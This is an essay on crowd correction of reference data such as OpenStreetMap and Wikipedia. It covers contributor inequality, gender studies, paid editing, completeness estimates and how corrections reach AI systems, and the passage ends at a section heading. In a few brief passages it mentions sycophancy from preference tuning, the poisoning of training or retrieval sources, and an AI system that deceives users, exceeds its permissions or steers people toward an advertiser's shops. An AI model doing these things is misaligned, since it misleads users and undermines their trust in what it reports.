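# Crowd corrections as a check on what AI systems know about the world

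## What crowd correction is and how it reaches an AI system

Crowd correction means letting members of the public fix a record of facts that other people rely on. A correction can be a direct change, as when a Wikipedia reader replaces a wrong date, or just a report that something looks wrong. Records such as street maps and encyclopedias are called reference data because people and machines consult them as the standard for a fact. Volunteers have maintained large records of this kind for more than twenty years, and AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language now depend on them too. Developers train these systems partly on the records, and many systems also look facts up in them after training. Some systems also collect corrections from their own users, which count as crowd corrections too.

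### Citizens as sensors

Much of the evidence on how well crowds correct things comes from maps. In *Citizens as Sensors* (2007), the geographer Michael Goodchild coined the term "volunteered geographic information" for map data that members of the public create and correct, usually unpaid. The paper begins with a story from 1507, when Martin Waldseemüller, an obscure cartographer working in eastern France, drew the outline of a new continent and labelled it America, apparently influenced by a letter whose authenticity many scholars now doubt. He dropped the name from a later map, but it had already caught on, and it eventually covered two continents. Goodchild used the story to show how strange it had become for an unknown individual to name a place, since by 2007 official committees controlled place names in rich countries. The story is also an early case of a correction that failed to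 reach existing copies, which is a large part of the trouble with AI systems.

Goodchild argued for volunteer mapping partly because government mapping had been in decline for decades. The US Geological Survey no longer tried to update its maps regularly, and many developing countries had stopped maintaining national mapping at all. Satellites filled only some of the gap. In a companion editorial, *Citizens as Voluntary Sensors* (2007), Goodchild noted that images taken from above don't show what people call a place or what they use a building for, but the people who live there know both. The title refers to Goodchild's description of humanity as a network of more than six billion mobile sensors, each able to interpret what it senses. Goodchild answered the objection that mapping needs training by pointing out that recording a street name needs very little, and that drivers already trust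 a local resident's directions much as they would a professional's.

Goodchild was more worried about errors. Volunteered information is asserted, meaning that contributors cite no source or authority for it. Contributors can also make the same mistake. At the time, Google Earth's imagery of the Santa Barbara area was misplaced by about 20 metres over the university campus and by about 40 metres in the opposite direction over the city, and anyone who traced a street from it copied the error into the map. More volunteers tracing the same imagery would not have corrected it. Goodchild also expected sabotage once people began to rely on the data, and he ended the editorial by noting that ways to ensure quality and remove errors were still largely missing.

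### OpenStreetMap

OpenStreetMap is the largest volunteer-edited map database. Steve Coast founded it in 2004, while at University College London, because Britain's national mapping agency, the Ordnance Survey, did not give its data away. The map was still patchy three years later, when Goodchild printed its coverage of part of Dublin, which had the main streets, railways and parks but lacked many of the smaller streets and some of the names. OpenStreetMap's *Database* (2026), a page of running statistics, lists a total of 12.28 billion objects on 29 November 2026.

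About 11.03 billion of those objects are nodes, which are single points with a latitude and a longitude. A way is an ordered list of nodes that forms either a line, such as a street, or a closed outline, such as a building. A third kind of object, the relation, groups other objects together, for example into a bus route. Contributors describe what an object is with tags, which are pairs of a key and a value. A residential street might have the tags `highway=residential` and `name=Station Road`. Contributors may make up new keys when the existing ones don't fit, and the database now holds 116,518 different keys. It has about 4.03 billion tags, roughly one for every three objects, because most nodes are bends in a road or corners of a house and need no description.

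Editing OpenStreetMap requires an account. The site had more than 11 million accounts in November 2026, but many account holders never edit. One contributor suspects in an OpenStreetMap diary that the total goes up and down because administrators keep banning spam accounts. People who only want to report an error can leave a note on the map without registering.

A contributor makes changes in editing software, usually over aerial photographs, and uploads them together as a changeset. The OpenStreetMap Wiki dates changesets to early 2009. Software checks that the data are well formed, but nobody reviews the content before it enters the live database. Other contributors may look at it later, and one who finds a mistake can revert the edit with another edit that undoes it. The old, bad and repaired versions all stay in the public history, each with its time and the account responsible, except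 for a small amount of material that administrators have withdrawn for legal reasons.

### Where a language model keeps a fact

A language model, by contrast, produces text by predicting, a small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called weights, until the predictions fit a very large body of text. If enough of that text places a town's library on Station Road, the model becomes likely to answer "Station Road" when somebody asks where the library is. The model has no entry for the library that anyone could correct. The weights that produce this answer also help produce answers about many other things, and they do not change if the library moves.

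Developers can retrain a model on newer text. Researchers have also developed knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact. A third option, retrieval, leaves the weights unchanged. When a question arrives, the system looks up outside documents or data and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model answers from them. The answer can be as current as the source, but the system may not find the right source, or the model may rely on what it learned in training instead.

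### One street, two routes

Suppose a council renames Station Road to Jubilee Road, and a resident asks an AI system for the library's address and gets the old name. The resident can try to correct the error in two places.

The first is the shared record. The resident opens OpenStreetMap, selects the street, changes the value of its `name` tag, perhaps moves the old name to a separate tag so that searches for it still work, and uploads the changeset. Contributors often split a long street into several ways, for instance where the speed limit changes, so a newcomer may rename one piece and miss the others. Once the resident has renamed them all, the database has the new name, but most people and programs read copies of it, which their operators refresh on their own schedules. An AI system that uses retrieval will give the new name once its copy is up to date. A system that answers from its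 weights will keep giving the old one until its developer trains a new model, and perhaps after that too, since years of web pages, timetables and restaurant reviews will still list the library on Station Road.

The resident could instead tell the AI system directly. Typing "it's Jubilee Road now" may well change the next answer, because the model works from the conversation so far. But it does not change the model's weights, so the next person to ask will get Station Road again unless the developer has built a way to carry corrections over. Many chatbots also have a button for marking an answer as bad. The developer may use these ratings for preference tuning, which trains a model towards answers that people rated well and away from those they rated badly. But a thumbs-down on the library's address does not supply the correct street name, and a rating measures whether somebody liked an answer,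 which is only loosely related to whether it was true. Training on what people like can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users or pleases them at the expense of accuracy. It might agree just as readily with a user who wrongly insisted that the street was still Station Road.

The routes differ most in who can see the correction. A neighbour can inspect the change to the map, check it against the street sign and revert it if it is wrong. One repair also benefits other maps and AI systems built on the same database. Feedback to a chatbot normally goes to one company, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone read it or what it changed. But feedback starts from the chatbot's error, which is a clear advantage, because someone who fixes the map may not know which systems were giving the wrong address, or why.

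### Oversight of facts

Crowd correction is a limited form of oversight. People outside the developer can notice that a system is wrong about the world, and on the first route they can fix the source of the error without the developer's permission. They need no access to the weights and no technical knowledge of AI. The developer still decides which records a system consults and when to train it again, so the public can make the right fact available to a model but cannot make the model use it. This openness to outsiders also allows poisoning, the deliberate placing of false material where a model will learn from it or look it up.

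Crowd correction can fix errors of fact. It does not correct a model's aims, meaning whatever its training has disposed it to pursue, or its conduct, such as whether it deceives users or exceeds its permissions when acting for them. A system with a perfect street map could still route people past a paying advertiser's shops, and editing the map would not prevent that.

### How much there is to repair

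Even the strongest models fail to answer many factual questions correctly, and some usually guess in those cases. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark, AA-Omniscience, whose current version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The questions cover business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities, and they test what a model has stored, not what it could look up. A model may answer or decline. The highest accuracy listed in the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* around the start of November 2026 was 68%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

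The firm's second measure, the hallucination rate, concerns what a model does with the questions it fails to get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The models' rates differed widely. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. About two weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra still came second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so a model that stores more facts evidently doesn't always guess less.

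These percentages exclude the questions a model answered correctly, so Astra got less than 59% of all questions wrong. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means it gave wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, and a rate of 4% means it gave one or two. The questions are also deliberately hard, because Artificial Analysis removed those that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. Everyday questions should produce fewer errors.

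For crowd correction, a system's guesses matter more than the questions it declines to answer, because a user who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere. A wrong guess can look exactly like a correct answer, so only someone who already knows the fact or checks it can object. The resident of Jubilee Road will notice the old name at once, but visitors, who are usually the ones asking, probably won't.

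### Why the evidence comes from maps

Maps are a good place to study whether such objections produce an accurate record, because someone can visit a street, read its sign and measure where it runs. Researchers check a claim against an independent measurement or record, which they call the ground truth. For maps, this can be a field survey, but many studies use an official map instead.

This kind of comparison can separate errors that a single score would combine. Completeness is the share of real features, such as Jubilee Road, that the map contains. Positional accuracy is how close a mapped line is to the true one. Attribute accuracy is whether a feature's details, such as its name and type, are right. The renamed street does well on the first two measures but fails the third. For a chatbot's answers, researchers often have to assemble the ground truth question by question before they can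 make such a comparison.

The edit log is just as useful, because OpenStreetMap records the time and account for every change. Researchers can follow a street through all its versions, see how long a wrong name lasted, and find out whether a new or experienced contributor fixed it. Wikipedia keeps a similar history of each article. AI companies publish nothing comparable about the corrections their users send in.

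Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into OpenStreetMap Research Since its Inception (2008–2024)*, counted 1,926 publications on OpenStreetMap up to June 2024. The yearly number rose from one in 2008 to a peak of 228 in 2021. Early work dealt largely with how people produced the data and how good it was, while more of the later work uses the map for other research.

It is less certain how far the findings apply to other kinds of fact. Street names are easy to check, but classifying land use or soil types takes expertise, and Goodchild doubted in 2007 that untrained volunteers would do it as well. Questions about tax law or drug doses also take expertise, so good results from street maps are weaker evidence about crowd corrections in those areas.

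## Who submits corrections

Only a little over a fifth of OpenStreetMap's registered users have ever changed the map. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Stats* page lists 10 million registered users in the second quarter of 2025 and 2.25 million contributors. According to a hobbyist's count, Activity Workshop's *OpenStreetMap stats*, 36% of contributors had uploaded only one changeset.

### How unequally contributors share the work

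Economists measure inequality of income with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Researchers use it for edits too. Suppose ten people make 100 edits to a map. If they make ten each, the coefficient is 0. Now suppose nine of them make one edit each and the tenth makes 91. The formula compares every person's count with every other person's:

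$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of edits person $i$ made, $n$ is the number of people and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of edits. Only the nine pairs that include the busy editor differ, each by 90 edits. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 18 × 90, or 1,620. The denominator is 2 × 100 × 10, or 2,000, which gives a coefficient of 0.81, or 81%. If the tenth person had made all 100 edits, the coefficient would be 90%, the maximum for ten people.

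The measured values for OpenStreetMap are higher than that. Weigell (2023), in *Data coverage, richness, and quality of OpenStreetMap for special interest tags*, studied wayside crosses, the Christian monuments that stand along roads and paths, in the seven administrative districts of Bavaria. The Gini coefficients ranged from 93% to 99% for the crosses and from 91% to 97% for post boxes, a more ordinary thing to map. The coefficient would be 97% if 3% of the contributors did practically all the work in equal shares. The most unequal district was Upper Franconia, where a coefficient of 99% among 144 contributors means that one or two of them did nearly all the work.

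The German data cover only two kinds of object in one state, but American data show a similar pattern. Das, Hecht and Gergle (2019), in *The Gendered Geography of Contributions to OpenStreetMap*, counted edits to nodes in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. After they removed bulk imports and automated edits, which made up about 91% of the total, 91 million edits by 62,083 people remained. The busiest 2,000 people, about 3%, had made 95% of those edits, which implies a Gini coefficient of at least 92%.

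Edits are not the same as corrections, though. Anderson (2021) points out in *A 2021 Update on Paid Editing in OpenStreetMap* that a new rectangular building counts as five changes to the database, four for the corners and one for the outline, and that a new winding road can count as more than 50. Renaming Station Road to Jubilee Road counts as one change for each piece of the street. So the coefficients mostly measure who draws the map, and somebody who fixes twenty street names a year hardly affects them.

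Version numbers are a better guide to correction, because the number goes up whenever someone changes an existing object. In Weigell's data, 65% to 80% of the crosses, depending on the district, had never changed since somebody first mapped them. For post boxes, whose collection times change, the figure was 20% to 50%. Some of the unchanged crosses may have been right the first time, but the record doesn't show that anyone checked them, so most entries for crosses depend on a single contributor.

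### Gender and age

OpenStreetMap does not ask contributors for their gender or age, so researchers have to survey them or infer these details. Early surveys, mostly from 2010 to 2013, found that about 3% to 5% of contributors were women. In a study by Das and colleagues, three coders looked up the 2,000 busiest American editors and inferred gender from names, profile pictures and linked social media accounts. After leaving out 26 people who worked for mapping companies, they counted 57 women and 1,048 men, so 5% were women. More than 40% of the 2,000 editors remained unclassified, and women may be more likely than men to keep their gender off a profile.

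For *Quantifying gendered participation in OpenStreetMap* (2019), Gardner, Mooney and colleagues posted a short questionnaire in English to OpenStreetMap's user diaries and five mailing lists in August 2017. They offered £15 shopping vouchers to sixty randomly chosen participants. Respondents gave their usernames, so the researchers could link each person's answers to a public record of their edits. Of 326 responses, 293 were usable (38 from women and 255 from men).

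That makes 13% women, well above the figures in earlier surveys, but it may not mean that more women had joined. Gardner and colleagues note that a survey about demographics may have attracted women in particular. Even a random sample of 293 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, and this one was far from random. The respondents were about 0.03% of everyone who had ever edited, and they were unusually active editors who read mailing lists in English.

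The survey is more useful for comparing what men and women do because it is linked to real edits. The men had done significantly more on all 19 measures, from days active to tags added. But the researchers found no significant differences in how men and women divided their effort. Men leaned slightly towards changing existing objects and women towards creating new ones. That difference would matter for correction if it were real, but with only 38 women, the researchers could have detected only a large one.

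*Diagnosing Spatial and Temporal Biases of OSM Contributors* (Shin, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) also compared users aged 25 to 54 with everyone younger or older. Its 265 users, 35 of them women, came from the same 2017 survey, so the study does not independently confirm the gender gap. The researchers totaled each person's changesets by day of the week over their whole editing history. Men in the younger-or-older group averaged between 1,200 and 1,700 changesets for each day, while men aged 25 to 54 averaged fewer than 800. Few respondents were under 25, so the busiest editors were probably older men, and the researchers speculate that some had retired. But the younger-or-older group included only 50 men, so a few extremely active ones could have raised its average.

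Two studies of nearly the same people show how fragile such results are. Shin and colleagues calculated the chance that two randomly chosen changesets by one user lay in different countries. It averaged 71% for men and 55% for women, so men seemed to range more widely. Solomon, Sutton and colleagues, in *Evaluating geotemporal behaviours of OpenStreetMap contributors* (2024), applied the same kind of index to 230 men and 34 women from the same survey, but calculated it for each quarter from 2017 to 2023. By the end of that period, the women's edits were more widely spread than the men's. The studies do not strictly contradict each other, because the first covers whole editing careers, but neither supports a general statement about where women map.

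Women take a larger part in humanitarian mapping, in which volunteers draw roads and buildings to help with disaster relief or development. The OpenStreetMap Foundation told a reporter in *female participation in OSM* (2020) that women usually made up about 10% of people at its informal meetups, workshops and conferences, while humanitarian mapping events often had an almost equal balance. These were the board's impressions, but Gardner and colleagues also cite research that found significantly more women in humanitarian mapping. Organisers of these projects generally set the tasks, so volunteers have less say than other contributors in what goes on the map.

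### Do people map what interests them?

If men make most of the edits, the map may mostly show what men care about. This is a version of the self-focus hypothesis, which Brent Hecht and Darren Gergle set out in 2009. It holds that volunteer communities produce a disproportionate amount of material on what matters to their dominant groups. There is good evidence for it when the groups are defined by language, politics or where people live, while for gender, people usually cite a vote about childcare.

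In 2011 an OpenStreetMap contributor proposed the tag `amenity=childcare` for places that look after children outside school or kindergarten. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Proposal:Childcare* (2011) shows five votes for and nine against. Most of the opponents thought that `amenity=kindergarten` already covered it. The proposer asked one of them whether ten-year-olds in France went to kindergarten after school. Stephens (2013), in *Gender and the GeoWeb*, argued from cases like this that men had become the gatekeepers of local knowledge. A tag for swingers' clubs had passed with no votes against, and tags for brothels and strip clubs already existed. But Stephens acknowledged in a note that there was no way to determine the gender of everyone who had voted on childcare.

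The vote had less effect than the story suggests, because nobody needs permission to use a new tag. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Proposal:Childcare2.0* (2013) never came to a vote and its author abandoned it, although a 2018 CityLab article, quoted in The Map Room's *OpenStreetMap and Its Women Contributors* (2018), reported that the community approved the childcare tag in 2013. Mappers used the tag anyway. Eisenberg (2019), in *Add amenity=childcare to Map Features?*, counted 17,000 uses, and by then OpenStreetMap's default editing software supported it.

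Counting tags is also a poor way to find out what is missing. The CityLab article, which the investigative journalism network GIJN republished, compared more than 80,000 doctors on the map with nearly 1,500 gynaecology facilities and ten abortion facilities. But the gynaecology figure would leave out a gynaecologist whom somebody had mapped simply as a doctor. In *getting all knitted up with childcare*, the British mapper SK53 (2014) ran into the same problem with Nottingham council's list of 270 childcare facilities. All 55 day nurseries on the list were mapped as kindergartens, and most of the 66 nursery schools were mapped as schools. The playgroups were mostly missing, but they met for a few hours a week in church halls and community centres, which are hard to tag. Childminders work in private homes, and many don't want their addresses published.

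SK53 also compared two shop chains, expecting male mappers to have favoured Games Workshop, which sells fantasy war games, over Accessorize, which sells jewellery and bags. The map had 33 or 34 of more than 300 Games Workshop shops and 32 of the 240 British Accessorize shops, so mappers had neglected both about equally. The check was informal, as the post makes clear, but it started from a list of real shops.

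Das and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the edits themselves. Following earlier feminist geographers, they classed places of care, such as kindergartens and nursing homes, as feminized spaces, and places such as strip clubs and nightclubs as masculinized ones. They also added some others, including nail salons and barber shops. If people map what interests their own gender, women should have spent a larger share of these edits on feminized spaces. The opposite happened:

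| | Women's edits | Men's edits |
|---|---|---|
| Feminized spaces | 60 (68%) | 5,025 (86%) |
| Masculinized spaces | 28 (32%) | 825 (14%) |

This is a problem for the simple version of the hypothesis, but it rests on only 88 edits by women. When the researchers allowed for the fact that one person can make many edits, the difference was borderline. If men and women behaved alike, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 6% of the time. Most of the men's edits to feminized spaces concerned kindergartens (2,388) and nursing homes (1,564). Childcare centres, the disputed case, accounted for 16 of the women's 88 edits and 351 of the men's 5,850, or 18% against 6%, which is what the self-focus hypothesis predicts, though men still made nearly all the childcare edits. Shin and colleagues describe the result the wrong way round, with women editing childcare and men editing brothels.

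So a map made mainly by men will not necessarily leave out childcare, and recruiting more women would not automatically fill the gaps. Das and colleagues did find that men and women edited different places, with women's edits more concentrated in cities. But they did not compare the map with a list of real facilities, so we cannot tell from their study whether childcare centres are missing more often than strip clubs.

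Contributors' editing habits may also be more useful to look at than their gender. According to *Geographic biases are 'born, not made'* (2018), contributors keep to much the same places and kinds of place for as long as they edit. A hiker who starts with footpaths will probably go on correcting footpaths. If so, waiting for existing contributors to broaden their interests will do little for neglected subjects.

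### Paid editors

Some of the people who correct OpenStreetMap are paid to do it. Since 2016, companies including Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have hired teams of editors. The number of accounts linked to such teams rose from about 1,000 in 2019 to more than 2,300 in 2020. By March 2020, these teams had made the most recent edit to nearly 17% of the world's road network, measured by length.

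Anderson, whose 2021 update had Facebook's support, finds these editors by searching user pages for statements such as "I work for Amazon Logistics". The search found 95% of the paid editors whom Anderson had earlier tracked by hand, but it misses people who don't disclose their employer. Amazon's team did a large amount of editing in the United States, and a reader commented that much of it was adding driveways, which are useful to a delivery company. Another commenter, who used to work for the navigation company Telenav, recalled that in one year the company had supplied 17.7% of edits to the shape of roads but about 94% of road restrictions. Navigation software needs data on restrictions such as banned turns, which a volunteer might never bother to record.

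Tockner, Herfort and colleagues, in *Corporate mapping in OpenStreetMap* (2025), found that 36 countries, mostly with high or middle incomes, received 88% of all corporate edits between 2016 and 2024. They looked more closely at the United Arab Emirates, Colombia, Vietnam and Mexico and found no general sign that paid teams drove volunteers away, as some volunteers had feared. Corporate editing has declined since 2021, even though more companies take part. The study leaves the reason open, but it would be unwise to count on a company to maintain what its staff have added.

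### Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia is broadly similar. Estimates of women's share of its editors run from 13% to 18%, according to Das and colleagues, and some studies find a wider gap among the most active. A few editors also do much of the work. *Early onset of structural inequality in the formation of collaborative knowledge, Wikipedia* (2016) followed 863 datasets from Wikipedia and its sister projects and found that inequality in editors' contributions, measured by the Gini coefficient, tended to rise as edits accumulated.

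The evidence for the self-focus hypothesis is stronger on Wikipedia than on the map. A 2011 study by Shyong Lam and colleagues found that men and women edited different subjects in the English edition, and that articles of more interest to women were lower in quality. Biographies are a partial exception. Wikipedia appears to cover men and women equally well, though women's biographies are more likely to mention family and relationships.

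Das and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how much a contributor has to know. A woman can put a barber shop on the map if she has walked past it and read the sign, but she would need to know much more to write an article about it. The same probably goes for corrections. A passer-by can see that a shop has closed, while a mistake in an article on the history of barbering may stay there until someone who knows the subject reads it.

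## Which places and facts the crowd leaves out

Volunteers choose what they map, so the gaps in OpenStreetMap depend on where they live, what they know and what they find worth recording. *From Missingness to Motivation* (Ackland and Basiri, 2026) describes these gaps with the statistical term "missing not at random". A city's street register that has lost every tenth page still gives a fair picture of the city, but one that has lost the same number of pages from a single poor district does not. National mapping agencies miss things too, but they have procedures for covering their whole territory, whereas nothing guarantees that volunteers will ever map a particular street.

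### Estimating completeness

The most direct method is to compare the map with an official one. Researchers total the length of road in both, or the number or area of buildings, and divide the volunteers' total by the agency's. The result can exceed 100% even when roads are missing. In *Using Open Street Map Data in Environmental Exposure Assessment Studies* (2018), road completeness was about 90% in eastern Massachusetts but more than 100% in the Bern region and in southern Israel, even though parts of the Israeli region had poor coverage. If an official map has 100 km of road, and the volunteers have 90 km of that plus 15 km of new streets not yet on the official map, the ratio is 105%, but 10 km are still missing. Building counts can also mislead, because one map may draw a terrace of ten houses as a single outline while another draws ten. The main difficulty is that many poorer countries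 have no official data to compare with, and a volunteer map is most useful there.

Researchers can instead use satellite and population data to predict how much should be on the map. The crudest method flags places where people live but the map shows no roads or buildings. *TRIPI* (2024), a global dataset of roads, railways and parking, uses such flags to estimate how much of each country's road network is missing. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing OSM building completeness for almost 13,000 cities globally*, used population grids in place of official building data.

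*Analysis of OSM building data completeness using new data*, a post on Heidelberg University's GIScience blog, describes a model that Benjamin Herfort trained on cities with good building data to predict how much ground buildings cover in each square kilometre. Its inputs included population, night-time light, land cover, the density of main roads and a regional index of human development. If the model predicts 200,000 square metres of buildings in a square kilometre and OpenStreetMap has 50,000, the map is 25% complete there. The estimate depends on the training data, some of which were outlines that Microsoft's software had drawn from aerial images. Where the software missed buildings, the model will tend to predict too few and make OpenStreetMap look more complete than it is.

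The saturation curve needs no outside data at all. It rests on the idea that mapping starts slowly, speeds up as more people join, and slows down again as they run out of things to add. Researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the length of road on the map over time and read off the level at which it flattens. The simplest such curve is the logistic:

$$L(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $L(t)$ is the mapped length at time $t$, $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ sets the speed of growth, and $t_0$ is the time when half the road length is mapped. On this curve, the ratio of mapped to unmapped road, $L/(K-L)$, grows by the same factor every year.

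Suppose volunteers have mapped 20 km of a town's roads after one year, 50 km after two and 80 km after three. If the ratio of mapped to unmapped roads grows by the same factor each year, the town must have 100 km of roads. The ratio is then 20 to 80, 50 to 50 and 80 to 20, so it quadruples each year. The town's roads are therefore 80% mapped after three years, and this estimate doesn't require an official map.

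Now take a second town that also has 100 km of road. Its volunteers all live in the western half, and they lose interest once they have finished it:

| Mapped road (km) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Fitted ceiling | Estimated completeness | True completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 20 | 50 | 80 | 94 | 98 | 100 | 98% | 98% |
| Second town | 10 | 25 | 40 | 47 | 49 | 50 | 98% | 49% |

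The two curves have the same shape, so nothing in the second town's history shows whether its map is finished or its mapping community has stalled. The method can also fail where mapping is still growing fast, because the curve hasn't begun to flatten and almost any ceiling will fit. The true ceiling also rises whenever somebody builds a road.

Researchers are still looking for better ways to judge completeness from the map's own history. At State of the Map 2026, OpenStreetMap's annual conference, Eliya Levin presented an exploratory measure based on how the average geometry of features changes over time (*Assessing Data Completeness in OpenStreetMap using the Geometrical and Temporal Properties of Mapping Patterns*, 2026). Haklay's report on the conference, *State of the Map 2026* (2026), describes another method, which assumes that contributors add roads early and addresses last, and uses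 the mix of features to judge how far the mapping of an area has progressed.

### Most of the roads, a minority of the buildings

Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball, in *The world's user-generated road map is more than 80% complete* (2017), used aerial images to guard against false ceilings. They sampled 45 points in each country, laid OpenStreetMap over the images, and counted the stretches of street between junctions that the map lacked. The average view had about 72 stretches on the map and ten missing. Since 45 views give only a rough figure for a country, they used a statistical model that also drew on data from similar countries. The result agreed with the saturation curve in 61 countries, and there the researchers used the curve. In the other 124, two thirds of the total, the methods disagreed, mostly because mapping was still growing quickly, as in Brazil, and the researchers relied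 on the images.

Combining the countries, Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball estimated that OpenStreetMap had about 83% of the world's roads in January 2016, with a margin of error from 81% to 84%. The curves for individual countries added up to a similar 87%. A single curve for the whole world gave 97%, but they rejected it because the total was still growing at a steady rate. Of 185 countries, 77 were more than 95% complete, but the map had less than a third of the streets in Egypt, Pakistan and China, which restricts private surveying. Income had no strong effect of its own, but countries with good internet access and open government tended to have more complete maps.

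Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball repeated the analysis with data from May 2017, and both methods gave 89%, according to their online *Supporting information* (2017). *Towards Modeling Road Access Deprivation in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) still cites the original paper as the reason for trusting OpenStreetMap's roads, so a figure in current use describes the map as it was ten years ago.

Streets were mapped most completely in dense cities, probably because many potential contributors live there, and in the emptiest places, where long roads are easy to trace from satellite images. Small towns and villages were the most likely to have missing streets. A later study, *Mapping roadless areas in regions with contrasting human footprint* (2024), instead found the worst gaps in remote, little-disturbed regions. Adding the unmapped roads shrank the areas that looked roadless in OpenStreetMap by 27%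 and 28% in its two study regions. The studies may disagree partly because Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball ignored unpaved tracks and skipped places where nobody lives.

Coverage looks far worse for buildings. Herfort's study used map data from January 2023 for 13,189 cities, home to about half the world's population. Building data were more than 80% complete in 1,848 cities, which held 16% of the urban population, and less than 20% complete in 9,163 cities, which held 48%. The average city was 24% complete (the blog gives 21%), and regional averages ranged from 71% in Europe and Central Asia to 9% in South Asia.

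The road and building figures differ partly because outlining buildings takes much more work. A volunteer can trace a kilometre of street with a few clicks but has to outline each of the hundred houses along it separately. Roads also had more outside help. Imports supplied much of the American network, and the corporate teams that had last edited nearly 17% of the world's road length made less than 2% of edits to buildings. The two figures are also calculated differently. The road figure is a share of all roads, so the United States, which has 23% of them and a nearly complete map, raises it considerably. The building figure is an average in which a city of 50,000 people counts as much as Paris. But weighting cannot explain the whole gap, because nearly half of all city dwellers live where the map has less than a fifth of the buildings.

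The gap is closing slowly. When the Heidelberg group reran the model with newer data, average completeness had risen by 2.8% between January 2023 and May 2024, more slowly than in earlier years. Heidelberg University's GIScience blog doesn't specify whether that means percentage points, but either way the average city still lacked more than 70% of its building area. Building counts show a similar gap. OpenStreetMap had about 643 million buildings in 2025, according to *Building Bigraphs of the real world* (2025). OpenBuildingMap, which adds outlines from Google and Microsoft to those in OpenStreetMap, reached 2.7 billion that year, according to marksblogg's *2.7 Billion Buildings* (2025). OpenStreetMap therefore had about 24% of the buildings in the combined dataset. Its share of all buildings is probably lower, because OpenBuildingMap is nearly empty in China, South Korea and Taiwan, according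 to the dataset's own paper, *From Footprints to Functions* (2025).

### Old quarters and small towns

An average for a city can hide as much as an average for the world. Zanjan, in north-western Iran, has about 500,000 people and an old centre that differs sharply from the newer districts around it. In *Estimating the Quality of Areal OSM Data, A Case Study in Zanjan*, Fathi, Hosseinali and Khami (2026) compared OpenStreetMap's 2025 data with detailed official maps of the city. They compared the number of features and measured how much of the official area the volunteers' outlines covered.

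| Part of Zanjan | Completeness by count | Completeness by area |
|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 79% | 68% |
| Historical area | 47% | 39% |
| Deteriorated area | 43% | 32% |

The exact percentages deserve some caution because the official maps showed urban blocks and land uses, while the OpenStreetMap data were building outlines, and the two don't always correspond. The difference between districts is too large to dismiss because of this mismatch, though irregular old buildings may be harder to trace as well as less interesting to contributors. Herfort's estimates show similar divisions elsewhere. In Las Vegas, a few neighbourhoods had nearly all their buildings mapped, while large parts of the city had almost none.

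The contrast between urban and rural coverage is less visible because automated editing hides it. In *Not at Home on the Range*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2016) compared urban and rural places in the United States and China, in both OpenStreetMap and Wikipedia. American rural areas had more articles and more map features per resident than cities did. But the map features had fewer tags, and much of the article text came from bots (programs that edit automatically) or from people using batch-editing tools. A typical bot sentence gives the number of people, households and families in a town at the last census. In the median county of the most rural class, bots and batch editors had written 23.4% of the words in Wikipedia's articles about local places, compared with 4.5% in core urban counties.

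Johnson and colleagues also measured how much text came from editors with a local focus, meaning those who devoted at least a tenth of their edits about places to the county being described. These editors wrote 37.6% of the words about core urban counties and 4% of the words about the most rural ones. In a sample of rural articles, 61% of what they wrote was detailed local information, such as a town's history, compared with 24% of what other editors wrote. Much of the shortfall arises because rural counties have fewer potential local editors per article, with 467 in an entirely rural county and about 2,238 in a core urban one. The data are from 2014 and 2015, so the percentages will have changed, but villages still have few people to write about a large area.

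### Details that nobody can see from above

For *Global Contributors, Local Maps*, Sterling Quinn (2026) walked through Othello, a town of about 9,000 in Washington state, and recorded every named business, church, office and charity along two main streets. Quinn did this on 31 January 2026 and compared the results with that day's OpenStreetMap. The town's streets and building outlines are nearly complete on the map, so its coverage looks good at a glance, but the map correctly identified only 29 of the 154 institutions (19%). The rest were absent or appeared only as plain buildings. The map included half of the national chain stores (13 of 26) but only 16 of the 128 other institutions, and it lacked the food bank, the police department and the school district's headquarters.

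Two commercial streets in one town are a small sample, but Goodchild's point that images from above don't show names or uses applies everywhere. *Building Bigraphs of the real world* reports that only about 13% of the buildings in OpenStreetMap worldwide have a name or a full street address. Many of the rest are sheds and houses that don't need a name, though most houses have an address that could be recorded.

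Other details take expertise as well as a visit to record. Haklay reports that attributes for dams in rural areas are less than 1% complete. Alessandro Sarretta's *Towards an OpenStreetMap-based open database of transversal torrent control structures* (2026), presented at the same conference, covers check dams, the low barriers that engineers build across mountain torrents. Published indices of flood and debris risk need particular facts about each structure, and Sarretta found that OpenStreetMap contributors in Europe had recorded very few of these facts. A dam can therefore be mapped in the right place but lack the details needed to judge whether the valley below is safe. Some features can't be seen even by someone at the site. Streams that run through underground pipes are persistently missing, which weakens analyses of flood and dengue risk, according to OSGeo's *Mapping What's Hidden*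 (2026).

### What imports, campaigns and software fill in

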